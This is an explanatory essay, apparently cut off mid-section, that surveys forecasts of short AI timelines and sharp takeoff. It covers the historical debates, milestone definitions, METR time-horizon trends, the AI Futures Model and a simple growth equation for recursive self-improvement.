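# Short AI timelines with a sharp takeoff: how probable researchers think it is, and why they hesitate to say so

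## What the view claims: soon, sudden, and both together

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level at research to far above it. Researchers have argued about both for decades, mostly within the small field that studies the risks of advanced AI. Some now expect a short timeline and a sharp takeoff. They think AI will do AI research by itself within a few years, and that within months of that its capabilities will rise by as much as they used to in many years.

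The view combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that a particular milestone, such as the full automation of AI research, is only a few years away (a short timeline). The second is that AI will then take months or less, rather than years, to get far beyond human researchers (a sharp takeoff, also called a fast or hard takeoff, or "foom"). Trends in what AI systems can do are direct evidence about the timeline but much weaker evidence about the takeoff, because nobody has yet watched an AI system run a research programme without people.

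Recursive self-improvement connects the claims: AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. An automated researcher would start a sharp takeoff if this process is strong, but would otherwise just be a useful product.

### From Good to the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's argument shows that this loop could exist, but it gives no figure for how long each cycle would take. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, later opened his paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*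 with Good's paragraph and asked how fast the returns come when a mind uses its intelligence to improve itself.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that error provides little evidence about the speed claim, which can be tested only once the machine exists.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made both claims together at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly different text of the same essay, he conceded that AI enthusiasts had already spent thirty years promising results in thirty years. To keep his own date from receding,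 he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that progress will go much faster once something smarter than people is driving it, but he didn't give a number for the speed.

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the point with the economist Robin Hanson, who defended gradual change. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson's position has since lost some relevance because machine learning advanced much faster than brain uploading, the copying of human minds into computers. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took over the gradualist side with his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which revived some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones.

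These older debates often did not distinguish between two kinds of suddenness. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separates "sudden emergence", in which human-level AI arrives with little warning, from an "explosive aftermath", in which very fast change follows its arrival. Either could happen without the other, so human-level AI could arrive by small, visible steps and still have an explosive aftermath. Today's claim about speed is mainly about the aftermath.

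### Which milestone, and whose date

Much of the public argument uses the term AGI (artificial general intelligence), which roughly means AI that can do almost everything a person can. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have largely stopped using the term in their technical work because people define it so differently. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a sequence of narrower milestones instead.

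The lowest capability level that matters here is the Automated Coder. An AI reaches this level if a present-day AI company could run it on 5% of the company's computing power, lose all its human programmers, and still move as fast as it would with the programmers and no AI.

The next level up is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which makes human AI researchers obsolete. It must also have "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Using 1% of the company's computing power, it must supply as much research taste as a staff in which every researcher is as good as the best one.

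A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. The working test is whether it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. A superintelligence must meet a higher standard, exceeding the best human by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median professional. If the best diagnostician is three units above the median one, a superintelligence is nine units above the median.

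Transformative AI is a different sort of milestone because it is defined by its effects. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, used the term to mean AI with an impact at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. An AI in a data centre could be a superintelligence for some time before it had that much impact.

Now suppose two forecasters agree on everything. Both expect exactly this course of events (the dates are invented):

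| Milestone | Short description | Imagined date |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replaces an AI company's programmers | January 2029 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Replaces its researchers as well | January 2031 |
| TED-AI | Matches top experts at nearly all cognitive work | April 2032 |
| Superintelligence | Far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it | January 2033 |
| Transformative AI | Changes the world as the industrial revolution did | January 2036 |

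Two forecasters who expect the same events can give dates for "AGI" seven years apart if one means the Automated Coder (2029) and the other means a transformed world (2036). In their shared forecast, superintelligence arrives four years after the Automated Coder but nine months after TED-AI, so the takeoff is sharp by the usual definition only when counted from TED-AI. Someone who picks an easier milestone will therefore report an earlier date and a slower takeoff, even if they expect the same things to happen.

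The AI Futures Project recounts a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The two wordings are not equivalent, but it is hard to see how they could be 69 years apart. Respondents were presumably reacting to the phrasing as much as to any picture of the future. A date for "AGI", whether from a survey or a chief executive, therefore carries little information without a definition.

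### Three ways to measure a takeoff

The simplest measure of takeoff speed is the calendar time between two milestones. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* measured from human-level AI. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, it called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. A six-month takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale, but most people who now write about the subject would call it fast.

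Other researchers measure takeoff over different intervals. The AI Futures Project measures from Automated Coder to superintelligence. Tom Davidson, who built a widely used model of takeoff, asked how long it takes to get from AI that could automate 20% of jobs to AI that could automate all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* stresses that "could" means clever enough in principle, whether or not any firm has installed it. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson also gives a best guess of under a year from AGI to superintelligence, unless humanity chooses to go slower. Whether he counts as a believer in a sharp takeoff depends on which interval is used.

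Another weakness of calendar time is that its endpoints are vague. It is difficult to say how "super" a superintelligence has to be without saying what it can do in the world. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes a measure that avoids this problem. The baseline is the average pace at which human scientists and engineers have advanced physical technology over the last twenty years or so, in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. Supposing that AI can do all the intellectual work of those scientists and engineers in 2028, the measure is how many years of progress at that pace each calendar year will bring.

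In the fast view, as Cotra describes it, physical technology changes very little at first because the AI spends months improving its own software. Then technologies that would have taken human researchers centuries arrive within months, weeks or days. In the slow view, AI still accelerates its own development, but the feedback loop is complete only when machines also make the chips and other physical equipment, so the acceleration is more gradual and becomes visible earlier. Even so, the world becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra also describes a position with no takeoff, in which automated science speeds up research modestly or merely keeps it from stagnating.

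AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also uses years of progress as its unit, but covers only sudden jumps, measuring each by the number of years of earlier progress it equals. The group has not been persuaded by any argument that a large jump is more likely in AI than in other technologies, where such jumps are very rare. This is an argument against sudden emergence, but progress could still be steep without any single large jump.

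The last measure, which Christiano proposed in 2018, uses world economic output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year doubling begins. The four years must end before the one year starts, since otherwise every growing economy would pass. At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, which the world has never seen, so even a "slow" takeoff would be an upheaval.

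*A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates the scale of the upheaval with an example. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 1, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling occurs when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was barely above 1. The total therefore almost doubled in those four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference. By Christiano's test, this is a slow takeoff. But the yearly growth rates are about 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and then 100%, and a person living through it would see nothing odd until the second or third year.

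In this toy economy, the dividing line between a slow and a fast takeoff is AI output tripling each year. If AI output multiplies by *g* each year, the first year in which total output doubles starts when AI output is 1/(*g* − 2) times human output. Total output has reached twice human output by then only if *g* is 3 or less. With tenfold growth, the doubling year starts when AI output is only an eighth of human output, so there is no earlier four-year doubling and the takeoff is fast.

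### Why a slower takeoff can mean more change, earlier

Christiano concluded from his test that AI has a larger impact sooner if takeoff is slow. He wrote that the main disagreement is about what happens before superintelligence. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems are already transforming the economy in the years leading up to superintelligence, whereas in a fast one the world looks fairly ordinary until shortly before it arrives. If both takeoffs reach superintelligence on the same day, AI's impact is greater at every earlier point in the slow one.

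He defended the slow curve by arguing that a worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as much impact as the real one. The worse version should therefore arrive first and change the world before AGI does.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky objects to the word "sooner" in Christiano's essay. He argues that the two sides disagree on when superintelligence becomes reachable, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later than he does, counting from today. This seems right, but it does not refute Christiano. A slow takeoff brings large effects sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence, though not necessarily relative to the present. Cotra notes that people who expect slower takeoffs probably also expect a later start.

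Yudkowsky's deeper objection was to inferring "almost as much impact" from "almost as good". He pointed out that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of the effect on the planet. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will select AI for usefulness at every stage, and traits under direct selection tend to improve smoothly. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was explaining away the one relevant precedent in order to return to an intuition.

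They also disagreed about whether output is the right thing to watch. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay near its trend until the world ended abruptly, because regulation and habit, rather than technology, limit how fast the economy absorbs inventions. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good if approval takes most of a year. If he is right, Christiano's test would give a result only after everyone was dead, which is a real defect in a warning sign even for readers who find that scenario improbable. Davidson addresses this by distinguishing the speed at which AI capabilities improve from the speed at which their impact on the world grows.

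Cotra joined Yudkowsky and Christiano in a follow-up discussion that year. The participants disagreed less sharply than summaries such as *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* suggest. These summaries present the exchanges as a debate between soft takeoff, a continuous ramp, and hard takeoff, a phase change, but Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten.

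The term "slow takeoff" has made all this harder to discuss. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that people hear it and infer a distant date, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. That is a fair complaint, since "slow" in Christiano's sense describes the shape of the climb, and a slow takeoff could still begin next year.

### The four combinations

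Kokotajlo and Lifland are the clearest current example of the soon-and-sudden view. Their 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI systems that automate AI research and reach superintelligence soon afterwards. In December 2025, Kokotajlo still expected roughly the same sequence of events, perhaps a year or two slower. Their claim about speed is a matter of degree, since Lifland gave a 30% chance that the step from Automated Coder to superintelligence takes less than a year, and a 60% chance that it takes less than three years.

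The newsletter AI as Normal Technology takes about as extreme a version as possible of the view that AGI could arrive soon but change the world gradually. Its essay *AGI is not a milestone* allows that it isn't crazy to call OpenAI's 2025 model o3 AGI, and concludes that this reveals more about the term than about the model. The essay argues that no capability threshold has special significance, that AGI will have no immediate impact on the world, and that even a long-run transformation of the economy is uncertain. Other people think soon and gradual is the combination to aim for. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reasons that only a handful of laboratories lead the field now, so they could coordinate to move slowly through takeoff more easily than a larger number could later.

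Vinge's 1993 forecast is an example of a later but sudden takeoff. He expected a wait of up to 37 years and then a rapid end to the human era. Kokotajlo has mentioned a modern reason to take this combination seriously. If the decisive methods arrive late, enormous amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then, and the first system to cross the threshold could use all of it at once.

In 2021, Christiano thought transformative AI was unlikely within ten years, and that a gradual takeoff was more likely than a sharp one.

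Date and speed are related, though. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, early dates and fast takeoffs tend to occur together. Among runs that fully automate coding in 2027, 35% have a self-improvement loop at least as aggressive as the one in *AI 2027*, compared with 17% of all runs. The modellers built in part of this correlation by assuming that AI which learns to code quickly also acquires research taste quickly, and Kokotajlo is unsure that the correlation is real. Christiano's test also links the two, because if superintelligence arrives within four years and output then doubles in a year, there is no time for the four-year doubling and the takeoff counts as fast.

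Of the four combinations, soon but gradual may have gained the most adherents. Cotra observes that a decade ago people argued over whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a century, while today even people who doubt that AI threatens human survival often expect AGI within five or ten years. She suspects that many of them pair a very short timeline to AGI with a very long one to a changed world, which would explain how two people can both predict AGI by 2030 and disagree about what follows. This is her impression, not a survey result, and she adds that the people with the very shortest timelines disproportionately have a mild form of AGI in mind. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Wilbin (2026), *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan...*, she put a good chance on the world of 2050 differing from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers.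 That would mean roughly 10,000 years of progress in 25 years, whereas many of the people she argues with expect progress to continue at about its usual pace.

Most of the practical disagreements follow from that gap. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, the first country to build AGI could probably impose its will on every other, but if the lead stays at six months, that country gets only a temporary trade advantage.

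## How the date of automated AI research is forecast

Forecasters once dated human-level AI by comparing computers with brains. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's operations per second to predict human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Cotra's 2020 report instead estimated the computation needed to train an AI comparable to a brain, and its median date was 2050. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues think this approach has held up surprisingly well. But in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced their current model, they argue that the rate at which AI systems improve on tests of coding and research work is now better evidence.

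### How METR measures a time horizon

A single benchmark is a poor basis for a long-range forecast. Models soon score close to the maximum, and researchers then need a harder test whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, got around this by measuring all tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to finish them.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick the shell script out of four file names. A task that takes about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a trading simulator run thirty times faster on graphics chips.

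To time the tasks, METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt them, and it recorded more than 800 attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. AI agents then made about eight attempts at each task, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. For every model, the researchers fitted a curve in which the probability of success *p* falls as tasks get longer:

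*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon describes how hard a task the AI can do rather than how long it works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

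The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). They trust this slope more than any single horizon estimate, because an unusually hard batch of tasks would lower every model's horizon together.

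In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and recalculated the doubling time, which was 196 days over the whole series, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that fixing a statistical mistake had cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo puts the current doubling time at 4 months and Lifland puts it at 4.5 months.

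Part of the acceleration may come from measuring difficulty in human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. The leading models crossed the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so the trend since 2024 includes some doublings that were easier to achieve.

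But growth stayed fast after that. In METR's January figures, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. It therefore doubled about every 3.7 months. Two models with wide error bars are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that the doubling time has returned to seven months.

### From sixteen hours to a month or a year

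In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

A work-month is about 167 hours. Kwa and colleagues chose it as a target partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month, once they have picked up the context of the job. It is 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, which is about 3.4 doublings. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or about 7 doublings. Counting from May 2026, the trend reaches them as follows:

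| Doubling time | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (March 2027) | 20 months (January 2028) |
| 4 months | 13.5 months (June 2027) | 28 months (September 2028) |
| 7 months | 24 months (May 2028) | 49 months (June 2030) |

The dates depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If the true horizon in May was 32 hours instead of 16, every date comes one doubling time earlier, but a doubling time of seven months instead of 89 days delays the work-year by more than two years. Even in the slowest row, the work-month comes before mid-2029, the central estimate Kwa and colleagues gave in 2025, because models have since exceeded the old trend.

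All of these dates are for a 50% score on a certain kind of task, not for automated AI research. Reaching that score might be much easier, for several reasons.

### What a 50% horizon leaves out

The forecast date depends on how reliably AI must complete tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons, the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, though both grow at about the same rate. A forecaster who requires 80% reliability therefore has to wait 2 to 2.6 more doublings, or 8 to 10 months if each doubling takes four months.

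Time horizons are much harder to measure at higher success rates. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) points out that some tasks aren't worth automating unless the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Nobody has measured horizons at such levels. To do so at 99%, METR would need around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty.

METR's formula still gives a rough idea. If a model's 80% horizon is five times shorter than its 50% horizon, the same curve makes its 99% horizon about 200 times shorter, which turns 16 hours into five minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that the curve may be different. If every further minute of work carries the same risk of failure, success has a half-life, and the 99% horizon is about 70 times shorter than the 50% one, or 14 minutes. The data can't establish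 which curve is right at such high success rates. If horizons double every four months, requiring 99% success instead of 50% makes the forecast date at least two years later under either curve.

How much of this delay applies to AI research depends on how easily someone can spot a failure. An agent that speeds up a program half the time is very useful, because a test shows at once whether it worked. The same success rate is close to useless when the agent is interpreting ambiguous experiments, because its wrong conclusions are hard to tell from its right ones.

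METR's tasks are all scored automatically. This matters because AI companies train their models heavily on problems that a computer can grade, so progress on such problems may be faster than progress on everything else. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons*, METR acknowledges that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

Kwa and colleagues tried to test for this. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at about the same rate as on the tidier ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objects that none of the tasks were very messy. The average score was 3.2 out of 16 and none exceeded 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The result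 therefore supports extrapolation only within the tidier half of the scale, which doesn't include research.

METR measures time horizons by how long tasks take people who are new to them, as a contractor would be. When METR tried the method on repairs to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. If that ratio held generally, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to one to three hours of work by someone who knows the project well, as AI companies' researchers do.

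The measurements are also least certain for the longest tasks. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have human timings, and METR relies on estimates for the rest. If those estimates are systematically wrong, the measured acceleration is wrong too. *How to game the METR plot* argues that much of the progress in 2025 depends on just 14 tasks of one to four hours. Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes, because its failure on every task in the next range pulled the fitted curve down. The enlarged suite helps, but the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 still runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

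I think these objections cast more doubt on the date than on the trend. A constant handicap, such as a factor of ten for missing context, delays the date by about 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the recent pace. A handicap that grows as tasks become longer and messier could delay it by decades, and METR's data contain little evidence about whether the handicap grows this way.

### Benchmarks plus gaps

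In his "benchmarks plus gaps" argument from early 2025, Lifland deals with these differences one at a time. He first chooses an endpoint, an AI that makes algorithms improve five times as fast as they would without AI from after 2024. He thought an AI would reach that point if it could automate nearly all research engineering and had research taste as good as an average company researcher's.

Next comes the closest available benchmark. Lifland used RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems on which METR gives human experts eight hours each, and he thought there was roughly an even chance that AI would master it by the end of 2025. He then listed what would still separate such an AI from the endpoint:

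- It would have to handle projects that take people much longer than eight hours.
- It would have to work with slower and less clear feedback.
- It would have to find its way around very large bodies of code.
- It would have to become much cheaper or faster than people.

For each gap, the forecaster estimates how long it would take to cross at the 2024 pace of progress, and adds time for gaps nobody has thought of. The forecaster then adjusts the total for changes in computing power and for help from AI along the way. Lifland's estimate was a few years, which made the endpoint seem quite plausible by the end of 2028. He called the crossing times the most important part of the argument and the part he was least sure of.

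One objection is that the list of gaps is biased toward abilities that are hard to measure. AI companies target whatever people can measure, so the abilities left as gaps are the ones people can't measure well. Progress on them should therefore be slower than progress on benchmarks suggests. The programmer who raised this objection found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would beat him in a coding contest but couldn't do his job for an hour.

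That example is out of date. The AI Futures Project notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached an annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion in early February 2026, nine months after its release. Customers wouldn't pay that much for a tool that only did well on benchmarks, so at least some of what was missing in early 2025 has arrived. The general point still holds, because a gap that no one can measure could still be wide.

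Another objection is that RE-Bench problems test engineering within known methods, while human-level AI might need new concepts. If it does, AI might automate the less important part of research and leave the important part to people. Defenders reply that the published literature contains many ideas that nobody has tried at modern scale, and that faster experiments would also help people find new concepts. Both replies are reasonable, but neither includes an estimate of how long it takes to find a new concept.

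### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model puts these considerations into a simulation. It tracks the computing power and the human and AI labour that go into research, and uses them to calculate "effective compute", which is training computation multiplied by gains in software efficiency. An algorithm that halves the computation needed counts the same as twice as many chips. The modellers run the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and acknowledge that many of those values are intuitive guesses.

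The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. In the original version, the modellers extended METR's trend to the horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need, then adjusted the trend's speed. They slowed it because growth in chips, money and staff may slow. They sped it up to account for AI that helps with research and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the one before. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so if such an AI is coming, the trend must become vertical at some point.

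But nobody knows when it does so, or which horizon is enough. Kokotajlo used to think an Automated Coder needed an 80% horizon of three years. In April 2026 he cut his estimate to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how the two guesses interact. Suppose the 80% horizon today is about three hours (a fifth of 16 hours) and the next doubling takes four months. A work-year is then a little over nine doublings away.

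| Each doubling takes | One work-year | Three work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 25 months | 27 months |
| the same time | 37 months | 43 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 57 months | 73 months |

In the top row, the doubling times add up to only 40 months however many doublings there are, so the horizon becomes infinite by then and the choice of requirement matters far less than in the bottom row. The full model is just as sensitive to the corresponding parameter. According to METR's January note, that parameter alone can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to set it with.

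In August 2026, the modellers responded to this weakness by adding two other ways of dating the Automated Coder. They prefer the one that uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a programmer. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no speedup, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. On these guesses, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

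Forecasts based on uplift have a much clearer endpoint than those based on time horizons, but their starting point is harder to measure, because people can time a task more reliably than they can judge how much faster an assistant makes them. If uplift today is only 1.2, the same calculation gives 33 months.

The other new anchor is revenue. The modellers fit a curve relating the leading AI developer's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. So far revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The modellers then guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Customers pay for usefulness on real work, which is messy in ways that METR's tasks mostly aren't, but revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers.

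Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident as a result. I would discount this agreement a good deal, because he chose the inputs for all three, and the modellers admit that they may have leaned towards values that confirmed what they already thought. The agreement shows that his beliefs about horizons, uplift and revenue are consistent with each other, but the anchors aren't three independent measurements.

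The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher. Once coding is automated, humans contribute only research taste, so the speed of this stage depends on how good the AI's taste already is and how quickly it improves. It also depends on how much research is slowed by a shortage of computing power for experiments, which extra automated coders would do little to relieve.

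The third stage covers what happens once people no longer contribute. Each improvement in taste yields more progress per experiment, while good ideas become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh that difficulty, each doubling of capability comes sooner than the last, and superintelligence can follow in months. Otherwise progress slows until more chips arrive. In August the modellers began to count the time needed to retrain an AI with each new batch of ideas, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely. They also clarified that their dates assume developers go as fast as the technology allows.

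A METR researcher built a simpler, related model to see how much this one depends on its more speculative parts. The simpler model leaves out full coding automation and superhuman taste, and its assumptions are deliberately conservative. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives late 2032 as the median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development. Even without the two omitted mechanisms, then, the forecast date is within about six years, provided that computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates.

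### Whether confidence is warranted

All of these methods assume that more of the same kind of progress will lead to an AI that can do research. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi denies that anyone has good grounds for confidence in this assumption. His opponent, Abram, put the probability of AGI by 2030 at about 60%. Both used "AGI" to mean something that can improve itself without limit.

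Tsvi argues roughly as follows. General intelligence probably depends on several algorithmic ideas, which a computer program doesn't contain by default. There is no strong evidence that current systems contain all or most of them, so we should be fairly uncertain about when people will find the rest, and spread our probability over a long period.

He thinks fluent AI is weaker evidence than it looks. When a machine does something we thought required general intelligence, we should conclude partly that the machine is more intelligent than we expected and partly that the task needed less intelligence than we thought. People tend to draw only the first conclusion. He also doubts that automation will help much, because most researchers have a fundamental idea once in a lifetime or never, and doing other work three times as fast doesn't produce one.

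Abram conceded more than one might expect. He agreed that the models he had used were poor at novel problems and needed far more data than people do. He described discussing category theory with an AI that explained the textbook flawlessly and then made basic mistakes on a slightly unusual question. (He hadn't repeated that experiment with reasoning models, so it says little about the systems of late 2026.)

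But he didn't think these limits were deep. AI companies had already changed their methods twice in a few years, first by training on human judgements and then by training on problems with checkable answers, and each change increased what a model could learn. In the BabyLM challenge, models trained on roughly as much text as a person encounters had reached the level of GPT-2. Tsvi was unimpressed because he considered GPT-2 a very low bar. Abram answered that the budgets were small and that he had previously expected even this to be impossible.

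His more important reply was that companies don't need a theory that covers everything that is missing. They can attack one weakness at a time and try again whenever they fail. AI also doesn't have to be creative to speed this up. Automating the laborious parts of research may be enough, because it would leave people more time to look for the next big change in method.

Abram also concentrated his probability in the next few years, because spending on computing power has been growing exponentially and can't keep doing so much beyond 2030 without something extreme happening. The current approach, if it works at all, will most likely work while spending is still growing this fast. If it hasn't worked by the time that growth ends, the chance per year drops, both because progress slows and because the failure is evidence against the approach.

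Tsvi seems right that the trends don't justify near-certainty, and even 60% requires a belief about missing ideas that no benchmark can test. But his premises don't support a very low number either. He put less than 4% on the companies' current work leading to AGI by 2030, and said he would disagree even with someone who gave 15% to AGI by then. A forecaster who had no information and spread the probability evenly over fifty years would give 10% to the first five years.

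The importance of the ideas Tsvi thinks are missing also depends on the milestone. Their absence is a serious obstacle to an AI that invents new fields, a smaller one to a Superhuman AI Researcher working within known methods, and perhaps no obstacle to an Automated Coder.

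## What would make progress sudden

In the last stage of the AI Futures Model, AI's research ability grows while good ideas become harder to find. How sudden a takeoff would be depends largely on how fast the ability grows relative to the difficulty.

### The feedback loop

Most attempts to model this race use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured so that *A* doubles when the same chips can do twice as much research work. Let *E* be research input, the amount of research work going on at a given moment. Then

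growth rate of *A* = *c* · *E*^λ · *A*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well research divides among many workers. When λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and when it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. When β is 0.5, software that is four times better is twice as hard to improve by a further 1%.

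For software quality *A* to grow at a steady rate, research input *E* has to rise just fast enough for *E*^λ to offset the fall in *A*^(−β). Each doubling of *E* then yields λ/β doublings of *A*. This ratio is the returns to research, or *r*.

While people do the research, input grows only as fast as companies can hire. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as good does twice as much research, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that *r* is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates by itself, which is called a software intelligence explosion. Good's argument left out the condition that *r* must be above 1. If *r* is below 1, progress slows until more chips arrive.

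Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes three months. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes 93% as long as the last. The times form a geometric series that adds up to 3/(1 − 0.933), or about 45 months. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, *r* is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and the total is about 10 months. In both cases the equation makes *A* infinite at the end of that time, so it must stop being true some time earlier.

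So an *r* above 1 isn't enough to make a takeoff sharp. The slower case lasts almost four years, and its fastest part might never happen, because software could easily reach its limits first. For progress to run ten times as fast as at the start, *A* has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/(λ−β)), which is a hundredfold improvement in the faster case but a ten-billionfold one in the slower case. The length of the run-up also depends on more than *r*. With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, *r* is again 1.2, but the run-up takes 23 months instead of 45.

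A takeoff can also be sharp when *r* is below 1. The examples assume that progress continues at its old pace on the day AI takes over, but a huge new workforce might make it jump. If the jump is fivefold, the 45-month run-up shrinks to 9 months. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, *r* is 0.83 and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last. After a fivefold jump, the pace then falls from the first day, but software still doubles almost 13 times in the first year, compared with four times at the old pace.

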